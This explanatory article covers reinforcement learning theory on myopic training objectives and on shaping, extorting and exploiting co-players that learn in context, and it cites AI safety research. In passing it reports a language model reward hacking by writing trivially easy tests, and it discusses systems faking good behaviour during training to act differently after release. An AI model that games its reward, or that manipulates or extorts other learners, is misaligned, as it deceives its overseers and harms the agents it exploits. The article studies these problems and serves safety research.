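# Shaping co-players that learn in context: when influence on another agent's learning becomes reward within the episode

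## What are episodes, myopia, shaping and in-context learning?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that observes a situation and chooses actions, using a numerical reward. After each period of practice, an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents practise in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. The other agents are called its co-players, whether their interests conflict or overlap with its own. Co-players usually learn too, so an agent can increase its reward by acting in ways that change what they learn. Researchers call this shaping, or opponent shaping.

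### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test bed is a game with two players and two moves, cooperate and defect. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), both from the same Google team, use the same payoffs. The row player's reward comes first in each cell.

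| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

All four cells follow from the fact that cooperating subtracts 1 from a player's own payoff and adds 2 to the other player's, while defecting changes neither.

In a single round defection wins whatever the co-player does. Against a cooperator it earns 2 where cooperation earns 1, and against a defector it earns 0 where cooperation earns −1. Both players face the same arithmetic, so both defect and both get 0, although each would have had 1 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. (A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given, fixed co-player.)

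Repetition changes the incentives, because a player can now make its move depend on earlier moves. The best-known strategy that does this, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation earns 2 instead of 1 in the round of the defection. In the next round, tit-for-tat copies the defection while the player cooperates, so the player earns −1 instead of 1. The defection has gained 1 and lost 2. If a reward one round away is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the loss shrinks to 2γ, and the defection still leaves the player worse off as long as γ is above one half. Permanent defection has the same threshold, because it yields 2 once and nothing afterwards, while steady cooperation yields 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is greater than 2 when γ is above one half.

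Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium when future rewards count for enough. So are two players who always defect, since each cooperative move against a constant defector lowers a player's reward by 1. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that most games of any complexity have infinitely many equilibria, some of them arbitrarily bad. Agents that learn independently to raise their own reward often end up defecting against each other.

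A known last round makes cooperation even harder. Defection is the best move in the last round because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore can't improve what happens next, so defection is best there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Weis and colleagues nonetheless use games of exactly 100 rounds, which they consider long enough for their small networks to behave roughly as they would in an endless game. This claim is about what such networks learn in practice, since a perfect reasoner who knew the game's length could still work backwards from the end.

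### Episodes, returns and weight updates

One such game of 100 rounds is an episode, a stretch of interaction over which training adds up an agent's reward. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual textbook account, in which an episode runs from the first time step to a terminal state and does not affect how the environment behaves in the next one. That independence no longer holds when another player in the environment carries lessons from one episode into the next.

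The return is the sum of the rewards an agent collects in an episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted by γ as above. Suppose an agent plays five rounds against tit-for-tat and cooperates in all but the third. Its rewards are 1, 1, 2, −1 and 1, for an undiscounted return of 4. If it had cooperated in every round, its return would have been 5. The defection in round three could not have influenced rounds one and two, so training uses only the part of the return from round three onward to evaluate it. This part is called the reward-to-go. It is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 for the defection and would have been 3 if the agent had cooperated instead.

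An agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed. When the policy is a neural network, its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters or weights, and a weight update changes these numbers slightly. Policy gradient algorithms update the weights to raise the probability of actions with a high reward-to-go relative to the alternatives and lower the probability of actions with a low one. Updates normally happen between episodes, after the algorithm has gathered a batch of them, so the weights stay fixed during play.

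### Two places where an agent can learn

The simplest policies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma are defined by five probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one such policy, with every probability set to zero or one. These policies depend only on the previous round, whereas a sequence model, the type of network that includes language models, can use the whole history. Ten rounds can unfold in 4¹⁰ ways, a little over a million, which is too many to write out a separate rule for each, so the network has to compress the history. Weis and colleagues use a small recurrent network that processes the game round by round and keeps a running summary of 128 numbers.

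Such a model can change its behaviour in two ways. In-weight learning is a change in behaviour through updates to the parameters, and it builds up slowly over many episodes. In-context learning is a change in behaviour in response to the context, the record of the current interaction that the model has read so far, while the parameters stay fixed. Suppose a model may meet either a tit-for-tat player or a constant defector, and is not told which. It could cooperate for a few rounds, read the replies, and then settle on cooperation against the first and defection against the second. Its weights are the same in round 100 as in round 1, so its behaviour changes only because its input has changed.

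Weight updates persist across episodes, but everything the model learned in context about its last co-player is lost if the next episode begins with an empty record. Weis and colleagues therefore distinguish a fast timescale within the episode from a slow one across episodes, and a single agent can learn on both.

Weis and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean goal-directed adaptation, in which the agent infers what sort of co-player it faces and moves towards the best response to that co-player. The boundary between learning and responding to history is not sharp. Tit-for-tat also responds to history, but nobody credits it with learning, and it applies one fixed rule to everybody, including constant defectors and unconditional cooperators.

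### Naive learners and shaping

A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. "Naive" refers to this assumption, not to ability. In one set of experiments, Meulemans and colleagues gave their naive learners the same network design as the agents that shaped them, but let them read only the current game. The assumption is false whenever the other agents are learning too. A co-player can also exploit it, because a naive learner's next update depends on the episodes it has just played, and the co-player's actions influenced those episodes.

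Suppose a naive learner starts out cooperating at random half the time. A co-player that always defects earns 1 per round on average (2 half the time, 0 otherwise). The learner loses 1 each time it cooperates and gets nothing back, so its update moves it towards defection, and the co-player's earnings fall over the following episodes. A tit-for-tat co-player earns less at first, about 0.5 per round, because it loses 1 whenever it cooperates. But each time the learner cooperates, it loses 1 and gets 2 back in the following round, so its update moves it towards cooperation. In the long run, both can earn 1 per round.

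Over 100 rounds, tit-for-tat gives up about 50 points in the current episode to influence what the learner does in later ones. A co-player that chooses tit-for-tat for this reason is shaping the learner. Shaping can benefit both players, as it does here, or give most of the gains to the shaper. The best-known example of the second kind is extortion, in which the shaper makes cooperation the learner's best response but keeps the larger share of the gain.

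Ordinary training gives no credit for the 50 points because the benefit comes in later episodes, after the learner's weights have changed, and each move's reward-to-go counts only rewards from its own episode. The established remedy is to lengthen the objective so that it includes the effect of an agent's actions on its co-players' learning, for instance by treating a whole chain of episodes as one long meta-episode. An agent trained this way is called learning-aware.

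### Where an objective's horizon ends

AI safety researchers call a training objective myopic if it is short-sighted, but the horizon can be either a single step or a whole episode. Step-myopic training counts only the immediate reward or rating of each action. Episode-myopic training counts the return of the current episode and nothing after it, as most ordinary reinforcement learning does.

The two kinds of myopia lead to different behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. Step-myopic training amounts to setting γ to 0, well below the threshold of one half, so it favours defection in every round, even against tit-for-tat. An episode-myopic objective with γ near 1 favours cooperation with tit-for-tat until close to the end of the game, because retaliation falls within the episode. An episode-myopic agent can therefore still plan a hundred moves ahead.

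One reason to prefer the shorter horizon is to avoid reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour its designers would reject. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action setting up a later one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming task and then write code, scored partly against those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward rose while its performance on independent, high-quality tests stayed low. When the researchers instead optimised each step separately and added an overseer's rating of how useful the step looked for later work, the model scored lower on the measured reward but much better on the independent tests.

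If the reward for writing tests does not include the later reward for passing them, training does not encourage the agent to write easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent will also miss good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee, and that training still rewards a single action that fools the overseer. They do not recommend the method for present-day systems. It removes the encouragement that reinforcement learning would otherwise give to multi-step hacks, but it does not guarantee that the agent never plans one.

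The longer horizon matters for a different fear, that a system might behave well during training so that it is free to behave otherwise after its release. Such a system sacrifices something now for a gain in another episode. *AI safety via market making* proposes training question-answering systems with one model that predicts a human's judgement and another that tries to change it, and it distinguishes the two horizons as per-step and per-episode myopia. It treats per-episode myopia as a likely requirement for safe reinforcement learning in general, but a hard one to verify, because once an agent plans over many steps, an inspector has to find out whether the planning extends beyond the episode. To check for per-step myopia, it would be enough to detect whether the agent plans over multiple steps at all.

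An episode's boundary is harder to define than it sounds. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive" episode, the unit developers choose to call an episode, from the "incentivized" episode, the period whose consequences training actually pushes the model to care about. In one of his examples, each day counts as an episode, and the agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. As he understands it, plain policy gradient methods learn to take the 1 point, so the two kinds of episode are the same in this case.

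An agent trained with a myopic objective can still learn non-myopic behavior. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, with the discount factor at 0. Cooperation helps only the agent's future self, so a step-myopic learner ought to defect, and simple algorithms did. But when the experimenters added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst performers in a population with copies of the best, the agents could learn to cooperate, because selection between agents favored gains that the inner training ignored. One ordinary algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes cooperated even without such a loop. Krueger and colleagues could restore defection by rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit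 from its earlier cooperation.

"Step-myopic" and "episode-myopic", as defined above, describe the training objective, not what goes on inside the trained agent. *Open Problems with Myopia* explicitly distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, where the first may produce the second but does not ensure it. Writers disagree about which of the two "myopia" should refer to.

A co-player that learns by updating its weights changes after the episode ends, so an episode-myopic objective doesn't reward influencing that change. A co-player that learns in context changes during the episode, when influencing its learning can still affect the agent's return. Does training on single-episode return then produce agents that shape such co-players? If so, what still distinguishes a myopic agent from one that shapes others?

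## Why does influencing a co-player that learns in context pay within the episode?

Training on single episodes rewards an agent for influencing a co-player that learns in context, but not for influencing one that learns by updating its weights. This difference comes from the formula that training uses to update the agent.

### The policy gradient

Let φ stand for the agent's weights, xₜ for the history it has read by round t, aₜ for its move and rₜ for its reward. The policy gives that move the probability π(aₜ | xₜ). J(φ) is the expected return, meaning the average return over many episodes played with the weights φ. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises J fastest. For a game of 100 rounds it is

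∇J(φ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | xₜ) · Gₜ ], where Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r₁₀₀.

E is the average over episodes, and the sum runs over all 100 rounds. ∇log π(aₜ | xₜ) is the change in the weights that makes the move aₜ more likely, and Gₜ is the reward-to-go from round t. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the form with a discount factor γ, where Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + ….

The formula is easiest to read when the policy has a single weight, the probability p of cooperating in some situation. The gradient of the log-probability is then 1/p when the agent cooperates and −1/(1 − p) when it defects. The agent cooperates with probability p and defects with probability 1 − p, so averaging cancels the denominators and leaves the reward-to-go after cooperating minus the reward-to-go after defecting. Training raises p when that difference is positive.

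Rewards from before the move cancel out of this difference. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, also gives a practical reason to leave them out. Their contribution to the gradient estimate averages to zero but varies from episode to episode, so including them makes training need more episodes for a reliable estimate.

Rewards from later episodes do not enter either, because J is an average over single episodes.

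The policy gradient formula has no term for the co-player. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) shows where the environment drops out of the derivation. The probability of a stretch of play is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to the agent's weights φ leaves only the policy's terms, because the environment's response to a given move does not depend on φ. In a two-player game, the co-player's probabilities belong with the environment's, because the co-player may react to the agent's moves but has no access to φ. Its reactions therefore affect the gradient only through the rewards in Gₜ that result from actual play.

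### Co-players that ignore history, learn between episodes or learn during play

Against a co-player that ignores history, such as a constant defector, the agent's move in round t affects only rₜ. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers reward-to-go by 1 in every round, so training pushes the agent towards defection. Tit-for-tat also follows a fixed rule, but in the next round it copies the agent's move, so cooperating raises reward-to-go by 1.

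A co-player that learns in its weights updates them only after the episode ends, so its learning affects only rewards after r₁₀₀, which Gₜ does not include. Methods that credit the agent for those rewards either optimize over a longer meta-episode or differentiate through the co-player's update, which requires higher-order derivatives and a model of how the co-player learns.

A co-player that learns in context also has fixed weights during the episode, but those weights determine how it adapts its play to the history so far. The move aₜ becomes part of that history and can change every move the co-player makes from round t + 1 to round 100. Those changes affect rewards already included in the agent's ordinary return Gₜ, so the designer doesn't need to add a shaping term, take a second derivative or build a model of the learner.

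Meulemans and colleagues make a matching observation about their algorithm, which they designed for co-players that update their weights during a long meta-episode. These co-players learn from a batch of parallel games, so a move in one game affects later play in all the others, and the algorithm has to correct for that. When their learning-aware agents play each other, no agent's weights change before the meta-episode ends, so the parallel games are independent and the standard policy gradient needs no correction.

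*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that an agent facing opponents with fixed strategies has an ordinary single-agent decision problem, with the history as its state, even if those strategies depend on the entire history. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that if the opponents look back only a fixed number of rounds, some best response looks back no further than they do, so a longer memory gains the agent nothing. An in-context learner may use the whole history, so an agent may need the whole history to exploit it fully.

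All of this holds for a co-player whose weights stay fixed while the agent trains. If the co-player also updates its weights between episodes, as it does when two agents train together, the agent's gradient is correct for the co-player's current weights but omits the agent's effect on later ones. The agent can then receive credit for influencing what the co-player learns in context, but not for influencing its weight updates.

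### A worked example

Suppose the agent and co-player play 100 rounds with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before. For the first ten rounds, the co-player alternates between cooperation (C) and defection (D), starting with C. It then works out exactly how often the agent cooperates in the round after each move, and plays whichever move is better for itself in all 90 remaining rounds.

The agent defects in round 1 and whenever the other player defected in the previous round. If the other player cooperated, the agent cooperates with probability p. With p = 1, this is tit-for-tat, except that it opens with a defection.

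Each time the co-player plays C, it loses 1 in that round and gains 2 in the next with probability p. Always playing C therefore earns it 2p − 1 per round on average, while always playing D earns it 0 because the agent always defects after a D. The co-player settles on cooperation when p is above one half.

The agent's return follows round by round:

- In rounds 1 to 10 the co-player cooperates five times, and each time the agent defects and earns 2. In the other five rounds the co-player defects, and the agent loses 1 with probability p. The expected total is 10 − 5p.
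- In round 11 the co-player has settled on C, but the agent is still answering the D of round 10. It defects and earns 2.
- In each of rounds 12 to 100 the agent earns 1 with probability p and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2 − p.

These add up to 190 − 94p for any p above one half. An agent with p = 1 earns 96, and an agent with p = 0.6 earns 133.6. An agent that always defects earns 10 in the first ten rounds and nothing afterwards, because the co-player has learned that cooperating doesn't increase its reward.

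The co-player earns 93 against the agent with p = 1 but only 17.8 against the agent with p = 0.6. It still cooperates with the second agent because 0.2 a round is more than the 0 it would get by defecting. The second agent is therefore using an extortion strategy, and the theory of extortion describes how much a player can extract this way.

### Episode length and the speed of adaptation

If the same game ends after round 10, the agent that always defects has 10 points, the agent with p = 0.6 has 7, and the agent with p = 1 has 5. Defection moves from last place to first, although the players and payoffs are the same. An ordinary policy gradient in the ten-round game would push p down to 0.

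The agent with p = 0.6 needs very little extra time to recover the points it gave up. It has 9 points after round 11 and 10.4 after round 12, so it overtakes constant defection in round 12. The agent with p = 1 draws level in round 14 and moves ahead in round 15.

The longer the co-player takes to settle, the longer the game must be for repaying to beat constant defection. If the co-player alternates for k rounds before it settles, the agent with p = 0.6 falls 0.3k points behind the constant defector in that time, then earns about 1.4 a round while the defector earns nothing. For large k, it catches up when the game is about 1.2 times as long as the co-player's trial period. In a game of 100 rounds, repaying 60 per cent of the time beats constant defection for trial periods of up to 82 rounds. With a trial period of 84 rounds, it earns 81.8 points and the constant defector earns 84.

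A co-player that learns only in its weights is the extreme case, since its trial period is at least as long as the episode. The table gives the agent's return in two successive episodes against three co-players: one that always alternates, one that alternates for a whole episode and then makes a single large update to its weights, and the in-context learner from the example. Real learning in the weights takes many episodes, but assuming a single update keeps the comparison simple.

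| Co-player | Agent always defects | Agent repays C with p = 0.6 | Agent repays C with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates for ever | 100, then 100 | 70, then 70 | 50, then 50 |
| Learns in its weights after the first episode | 100, then 0 | 70, then 140.6 | 50, then 101 |
| Learns in context after ten rounds | 10, then 10 | 133.6, then 133.6 | 96, then 96 |

Training on single episodes compares the agent's policies within the first episode, where the co-player that updates its weights behaves the same as the one that never learns, and defection earns the most against both. Over two episodes, the returns against the weight learner total 100, 210.6 and 151, so reciprocating cooperation earns more there too, but only an agent whose objective covers both episodes is trained on that gain. Against the in-context learner, the gain already appears in the first episode.

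Discounting has a similar effect to shortening the game. With the factor of 0.99 that Weis and colleagues use for their model-free agents, the three returns against the in-context learner are 9.6, 82.7 and 59.6, in the same order as without a discount. Below a factor of about 0.83, constant defection beats p = 0.6 even in the full 100 rounds. This threshold is well above the 0.5 at which cooperating with tit-for-tat becomes worthwhile, because tit-for-tat responds after one round and this co-player takes ten. The benefit of influencing the co-player therefore depends on the length of the episode, or of the part that keeps any weight after discounting, relative to the time the co-player needs to adapt.

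### When the co-player has to estimate

The example gives the co-player perfect knowledge of p after five trials, but a real learner would see only the five replies. Suppose it counts them and settles on C if the agent has repaid at least three. An agent with p = 0.6 does so in about 68 per cent of games. In the rest, the co-player settles on D and the agent earns nothing more. The agent's expected return falls from 133.6 to 93.4, slightly below the 96 that an agent with p = 1 earns without risk. The best p is now about 0.8, with an expected return of about 108.5. Noise in the co-player's learning makes the best strategy more generous, because a strategy close to the threshold often fails to persuade the co-player to settle on C.

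This version also shows how a single move gets credit for its later effects. If p = 0.6 for every later reply, repaying the co-player in round 2 immediately reduces the agent's reward by 1 point but raises the chance of reaching three repayments from 48 to 82 per cent. Reaching three adds 126.6 points from round 11 onward, so the expected net gain is nearly 43 points, all of which is included in the reward-to-go from round 2.

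From round 11 on, the co-player no longer updates its estimate, so each further repayment lowers the agent's reward by 1 without influencing the co-player. Because the same p applies in every round, the gradient sums the early gains and these later losses. At p = 0.6 the early gains are larger, so training raises p.

Policy gradient training doesn't always reach the gain. When an agent almost always defects, one extra repayment hardly ever completes a set of three, so it usually just lowers the agent's immediate reward. In this example, the gradient favors more cooperation only when p is above about 0.03. Below that, training leads back to constant defection, although far better strategies exist.

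*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that learning against an adaptive opponent can be statistically hard even when the opponent's rule is fixed and its memory is short. Observing the opponent's response to one policy may reveal nothing about its response to another. The result applies here only by analogy, because the opponents in the paper react to the learner's policies, whereas the co-player here reacts to single moves. The paper's algorithms work when the opponent responds to similar policies in similar ways, and a co-player that counts repayments comes close to meeting that condition.

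Experiments on a simpler task point to the same problem. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), an agent shares a kitchen with a partner that will only make certain recipes, and it cannot see into the other room without going there. The partner follows fixed rules and doesn't learn. The full method, which adds a reward for exploring, succeeded in 55 per cent of episodes, against 11 per cent for a general-purpose agent without that reward. Versions of the method with parts removed failed to explore and couldn't cooperate properly. All of these agents could have earned more of the task's own reward by playing better, but they would first have had to make a series of moves that seemed wasted.

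The training algorithm can also shorten the horizon without any change to the game. Weis and colleagues use a second method, Predictive Policy Improvement, in which a network learns to predict the course of the game and the agent favours moves that lead to high predicted reward. The agent simulates only 15 rounds ahead, which would reduce the expected gain from the reply in round 2 of the counting example from nearly 43 points to between 2 and 3. If the co-player waited until round 20 to react, the simulation would include the points the agent gives up to influence it but none of the points it gains later.

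Their model-free method, advantage actor-critic, can keep the full horizon. It compares the rewards after a move with a learned prediction of them, and a parameter λ controls how far the algorithm relies on actual rewards instead of further predictions. In the experiment where a new agent trains against a frozen in-context learner, λ = 1 performed best. At that value, the algorithm uses the actual discounted rewards up to the end of the game, which are the reward-to-go in the formula above, and subtracts a prediction that leaves the gradient unchanged on average. Whether agents trained in these ways learn to exploit such a co-player is an experimental question.

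### Suspicion and shaping back

The co-player in the example also stops learning after round 10, which an agent that kept count could exploit. Against the counting version, such an agent would reciprocate exactly three times, then defect for the remaining 90 rounds and earn 187. If the co-player kept updating its estimate, it would go back to defecting once the agent stopped reciprocating, so the agent would have to keep reciprocating to maintain its cooperation.

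The co-player also accepts any arrangement that gives it more points than defection, however unequal. If it insisted on a repayment rate of 0.8, the agent could get at most 114.8 points. If it cooperated only with agents that always repay, an agent with p = 0.6 would get a total of 7 points, less than it would get by always defecting.

Language models do not reliably behave like the accommodating co-player. In *SODE* (2026), a study of how language-model agents play against fixed strategies, cooperation collapsed quickly when some of the agents met an extortionate player, and both sides ended up with payoffs close to those of mutual defection. Telling the models to think about the long run did not prevent the collapse. The models also differed, and one based on Llama tended to keep cooperating, or cooperate more, after a betrayal. Extortion increases an agent's reward only against a co-player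 that gives in to it, and training against one that doesn't would push the agent towards reciprocating more.

The co-player in the example takes p as given and does not try to shape the agent, which is reasonable because the agent's p never changes during the game. Suppose instead that the agent also adapts in context, and that refusing to cooperate for ten rounds would move it from p = 0.6 to p = 1. The co-player would lose 0.2 points a round by refusing, or 2 in all. It would then earn 0.8 points a round more than before the refusal and recover the loss within three rounds. These gains fall within the co-player's own episode, so ordinary training would reinforce its refusal, just as it reinforces the agent's extortion.

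## How much can a player gain from an opponent that learns during play?

A player who faces an adapting co-player can control how the two of them divide their earnings much more tightly than how much they earn. The evidence for control over the division comes from *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012), which showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relation between the two long-run average scores, whatever the co-player does.

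### Fixing the split

In the simplest case, the player alone determines the co-player's average score. Suppose the player cooperates with probability 3/4 after the co-player cooperates and 1/4 after it defects. With the payoffs used so far, each time the co-player cooperates, it loses 1 but raises its chance of receiving 2 in the next round by one half, an expected gain of 1. The co-player therefore averages 1/2 a round however it plays. Because the co-player's choices don't affect its average score, the player cannot steer a co-player that learns from that score.

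Extortion keeps the incentive to cooperate and skews the split. Let χ be the factor by which the extortioner's average reward exceeds the co-player's, and let s be a number that sets how sharply the extortioner reacts. An appendix by Meulemans and colleagues gives the general formulas, which for the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1 reduce to these probabilities of cooperating in the next round:

- after both players cooperated: 1 − s(χ − 1)
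- after the extortioner cooperated and the co-player defected: 1 − s(1 + 2χ)
- after the extortioner defected and the co-player cooperated: s(χ + 2)
- after both defected: 0

The factor χ must be at least 1, and s must be greater than 0 and at most 1/(1 + 2χ). Otherwise, some of the probabilities would fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

We can see why this works by counting the extortioner's move as 1 when it cooperates and 0 when it defects. In each of the four cases, the formulas make the expected change in this number from one round to the next equal to s × (the extortioner's reward − χ × the co-player's reward). After mutual cooperation, for example, the expected change is −s(χ − 1), which is s × (1 − χ × 1). Since the number is always 0 or 1, its changes can never add up to more than 1 in either direction, however long the game lasts. The average of the extortioner's reward minus χ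 times the co-player's reward must therefore shrink towards 0. Press and Dyson's strategies are called zero-determinant strategies after a determinant that vanishes in the original proof.

With χ = 3 and s at its largest allowed value, 1/7, the extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperated and never otherwise. A co-player that always cooperates loses 1 a round and gets 2 back with probability 5/7, so it averages 3/7. The extortioner averages 2 − 5/7 = 9/7, three times as much. Halving s changes the four probabilities to 6/7, 1/2, 5/14 and 0. The split remains three to one, but the extortioner reacts more slowly to the co-player.

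With the sharpest reaction, the formulas give the following averages against a co-player that always cooperates.

| Factor χ | Chance of repaying cooperation | Extortioner's reward per round | Co-player's reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5/7 | 9/7 | 3/7 |
| 7 | 3/5 | 7/5 | 1/5 |
| 100 | about 0.507 | about 1.49 | about 0.015 |

The agent that repaid cooperation with probability 0.6 in the earlier 100-round example was an extortioner with factor 7.

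In a finite game, the extortioner's score can differ slightly from the intended multiple of its opponent's score. Over 100 rounds against a constant cooperator, an extortioner with factor 3 that opens with a defection earns about 129.3 points, and the cooperator earns about 41.4. The extortioner's score is about 5 points more than three times the cooperator's, and with this rule the difference can never exceed 7 points on average.

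The formulas fix the ratio, but the total depends on the co-player. If the co-player cooperates half the time, the average payoffs fall to 9/14 and 3/14, and if it always defects, both players get 0. An extortioner therefore needs a co-player that adapts towards higher reward. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) summarises earlier theoretical work, which found that extortioners succeed only if they stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their co-players change theirs. An agent whose weights stay fixed during an episode can meet this condition against a co-player that learns in context. Two extortioners playing each other earn only the payoff of mutual defection.

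### What commitment is worth

In the right-hand columns of the table, the extortioner's reward approaches 1.5 and the co-player's approaches 0 as χ grows, which suggests a limit on how much a player can gain. Game theorists call the relevant quantity the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first when the other player sees the commitment and best-responds to it.

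In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the Stackelberg value is 0, because defection is the co-player's best response to any commitment. A player who can commit to a rule for an endlessly repeated game can do much better. The co-player can secure 0 by defecting, so no commitment can hold it below that. The first player's best outcome that leaves the co-player with 0 is an equal mix of mutual cooperation (1, 1) and one-sided cooperation (2, −1), which gives the first player 1.5. Extortion with a large enough factor can get arbitrarily close to 1.5.

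The count-keeping agent in the previous section averaged well above 1.5 a round, but only because its co-player had stopped learning. To earn more than the Stackelberg value, a player has to find a flaw in how its co-player learns.

### Learners without regret

Theorists of online learning describe a learner by a guarantee on its regret. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single move in every round, against the same sequence of opponent's moves. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Many standard algorithms achieve this without knowing anything about the opponent.

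A no-regret learner does not give in to extortion in the prisoner's dilemma, or even cooperate with tit-for-tat. Regret is measured with the opponent's moves held fixed, so each cooperative move lowers the learner's reward by exactly 1, and its regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must therefore shrink to zero. The opponent can gain at most 2 from each of those rounds, so its average reward can't stay above 0.

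The co-player in the previous section compared whole rules of play, including how the agent would repay each one, whereas a no-regret learner compares single moves. This made the co-player open to both persuasion and extortion. Whether an agent can shape an in-context learner therefore depends partly on whether the learner takes the agent's reactions into account. A learner that ignores them can be neither extorted nor persuaded into mutual cooperation.

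The prisoner's dilemma is a special case, because cooperating in a single round is never a best response. In most games, a commitment can make the learner's best response useful to the committed player. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a player, the optimizer, who knows that its opponent is a no-regret learner and plans accordingly. In a long enough game, the optimizer can guarantee itself an average payoff as close as it likes to V, the Stackelberg value of a single round, without knowing which algorithm the learner uses.

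In their proof, the optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is strictly better for the learner than every alternative. Every other move then earns the learner less by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose those moves in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof requires that none of the learner's moves is weakly dominated, meaning that no other move or mixture of moves does at least as well against everything the optimizer might play. It also requires the optimizer to know the learner's payoffs, which an agent trained by trial and error would have to discover.

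### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues also found games in which the optimizer earns more than V by a margin proportional to the game's length. In their example, the optimizer has two moves and the learner has three. The table shows the optimizer's reward first and uses 0.1 for a small quantity that shrinks in their proof as the game gets longer.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
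|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants the learner to play Right against Bottom. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 whatever the learner does, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

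Suppose now that the game lasts 1,000 rounds and that the learner always plays the move with the highest running total, counting what each move would have earned so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500. The running totals develop like this:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left for about 550 rounds, which gives the optimizer nothing. It then plays Right for about 450 rounds, because Mid, though now the better move in every round, has not yet made up its losses from the first half. The optimizer gets 2 points in each of those rounds, about 900 in all.

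The learner ends with about 0 points, and no single move repeated throughout would have earned it more than 0, so its regret is about 0. The optimizer gains because the learner still gives weight to the first half of the game. A learner that forgot those rounds would switch to Mid soon after round 500, and the plan would fail.

The result covers what Deng and colleagues call mean-based learners, which rarely play a move whose running total has fallen far behind another's. Multiplicative weights and several other popular algorithms are mean-based. The optimizer's task against these learners is a steering problem, because the running totals describe the learner's state almost completely and each move by the optimizer pushes that state in a known direction. Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best plan either has no more steps than the learner has moves or repeats a cycle of at most that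 many steps, and they left open how to compute it. Reinforcement learning is a general method for finding good plans in problems of this form. In the example, however, the first 500 rounds earn nothing, so an agent exploring at random would have little reason to keep playing the moves they require.

### Learners that cap the gain

If the learner in the example had looked separately at the 450 rounds in which it played Right, it would have seen that Mid would have earned 450 more points. Swap regret measures this kind of loss. It compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by replacing every use of a move with another move, chosen separately for each original move. A learner has no swap regret if this loss, averaged over all rounds, also goes to zero.

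Deng and colleagues proved that the optimizer can't average more than V against such a learner in the long run. To see why, consider the mixture of moves the optimizer played in the rounds where the learner played some move b. If b were not a best response to that mixture, the learner could have gained by swapping b for another move, so it would have swap regret. So b is a best response, and by the definition of the Stackelberg value the optimizer averaged at most V in those rounds. The same holds for each of the learner's moves.

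The optimizer also can't beat V in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, or when the learner has only two moves. With two moves, a learner can swap the first for the second, the second for the first, or both at once, and the regret for swapping both is the sum of the regrets for the two single swaps. A learner with no regret therefore also has no swap regret, which is why the example needed a third move.

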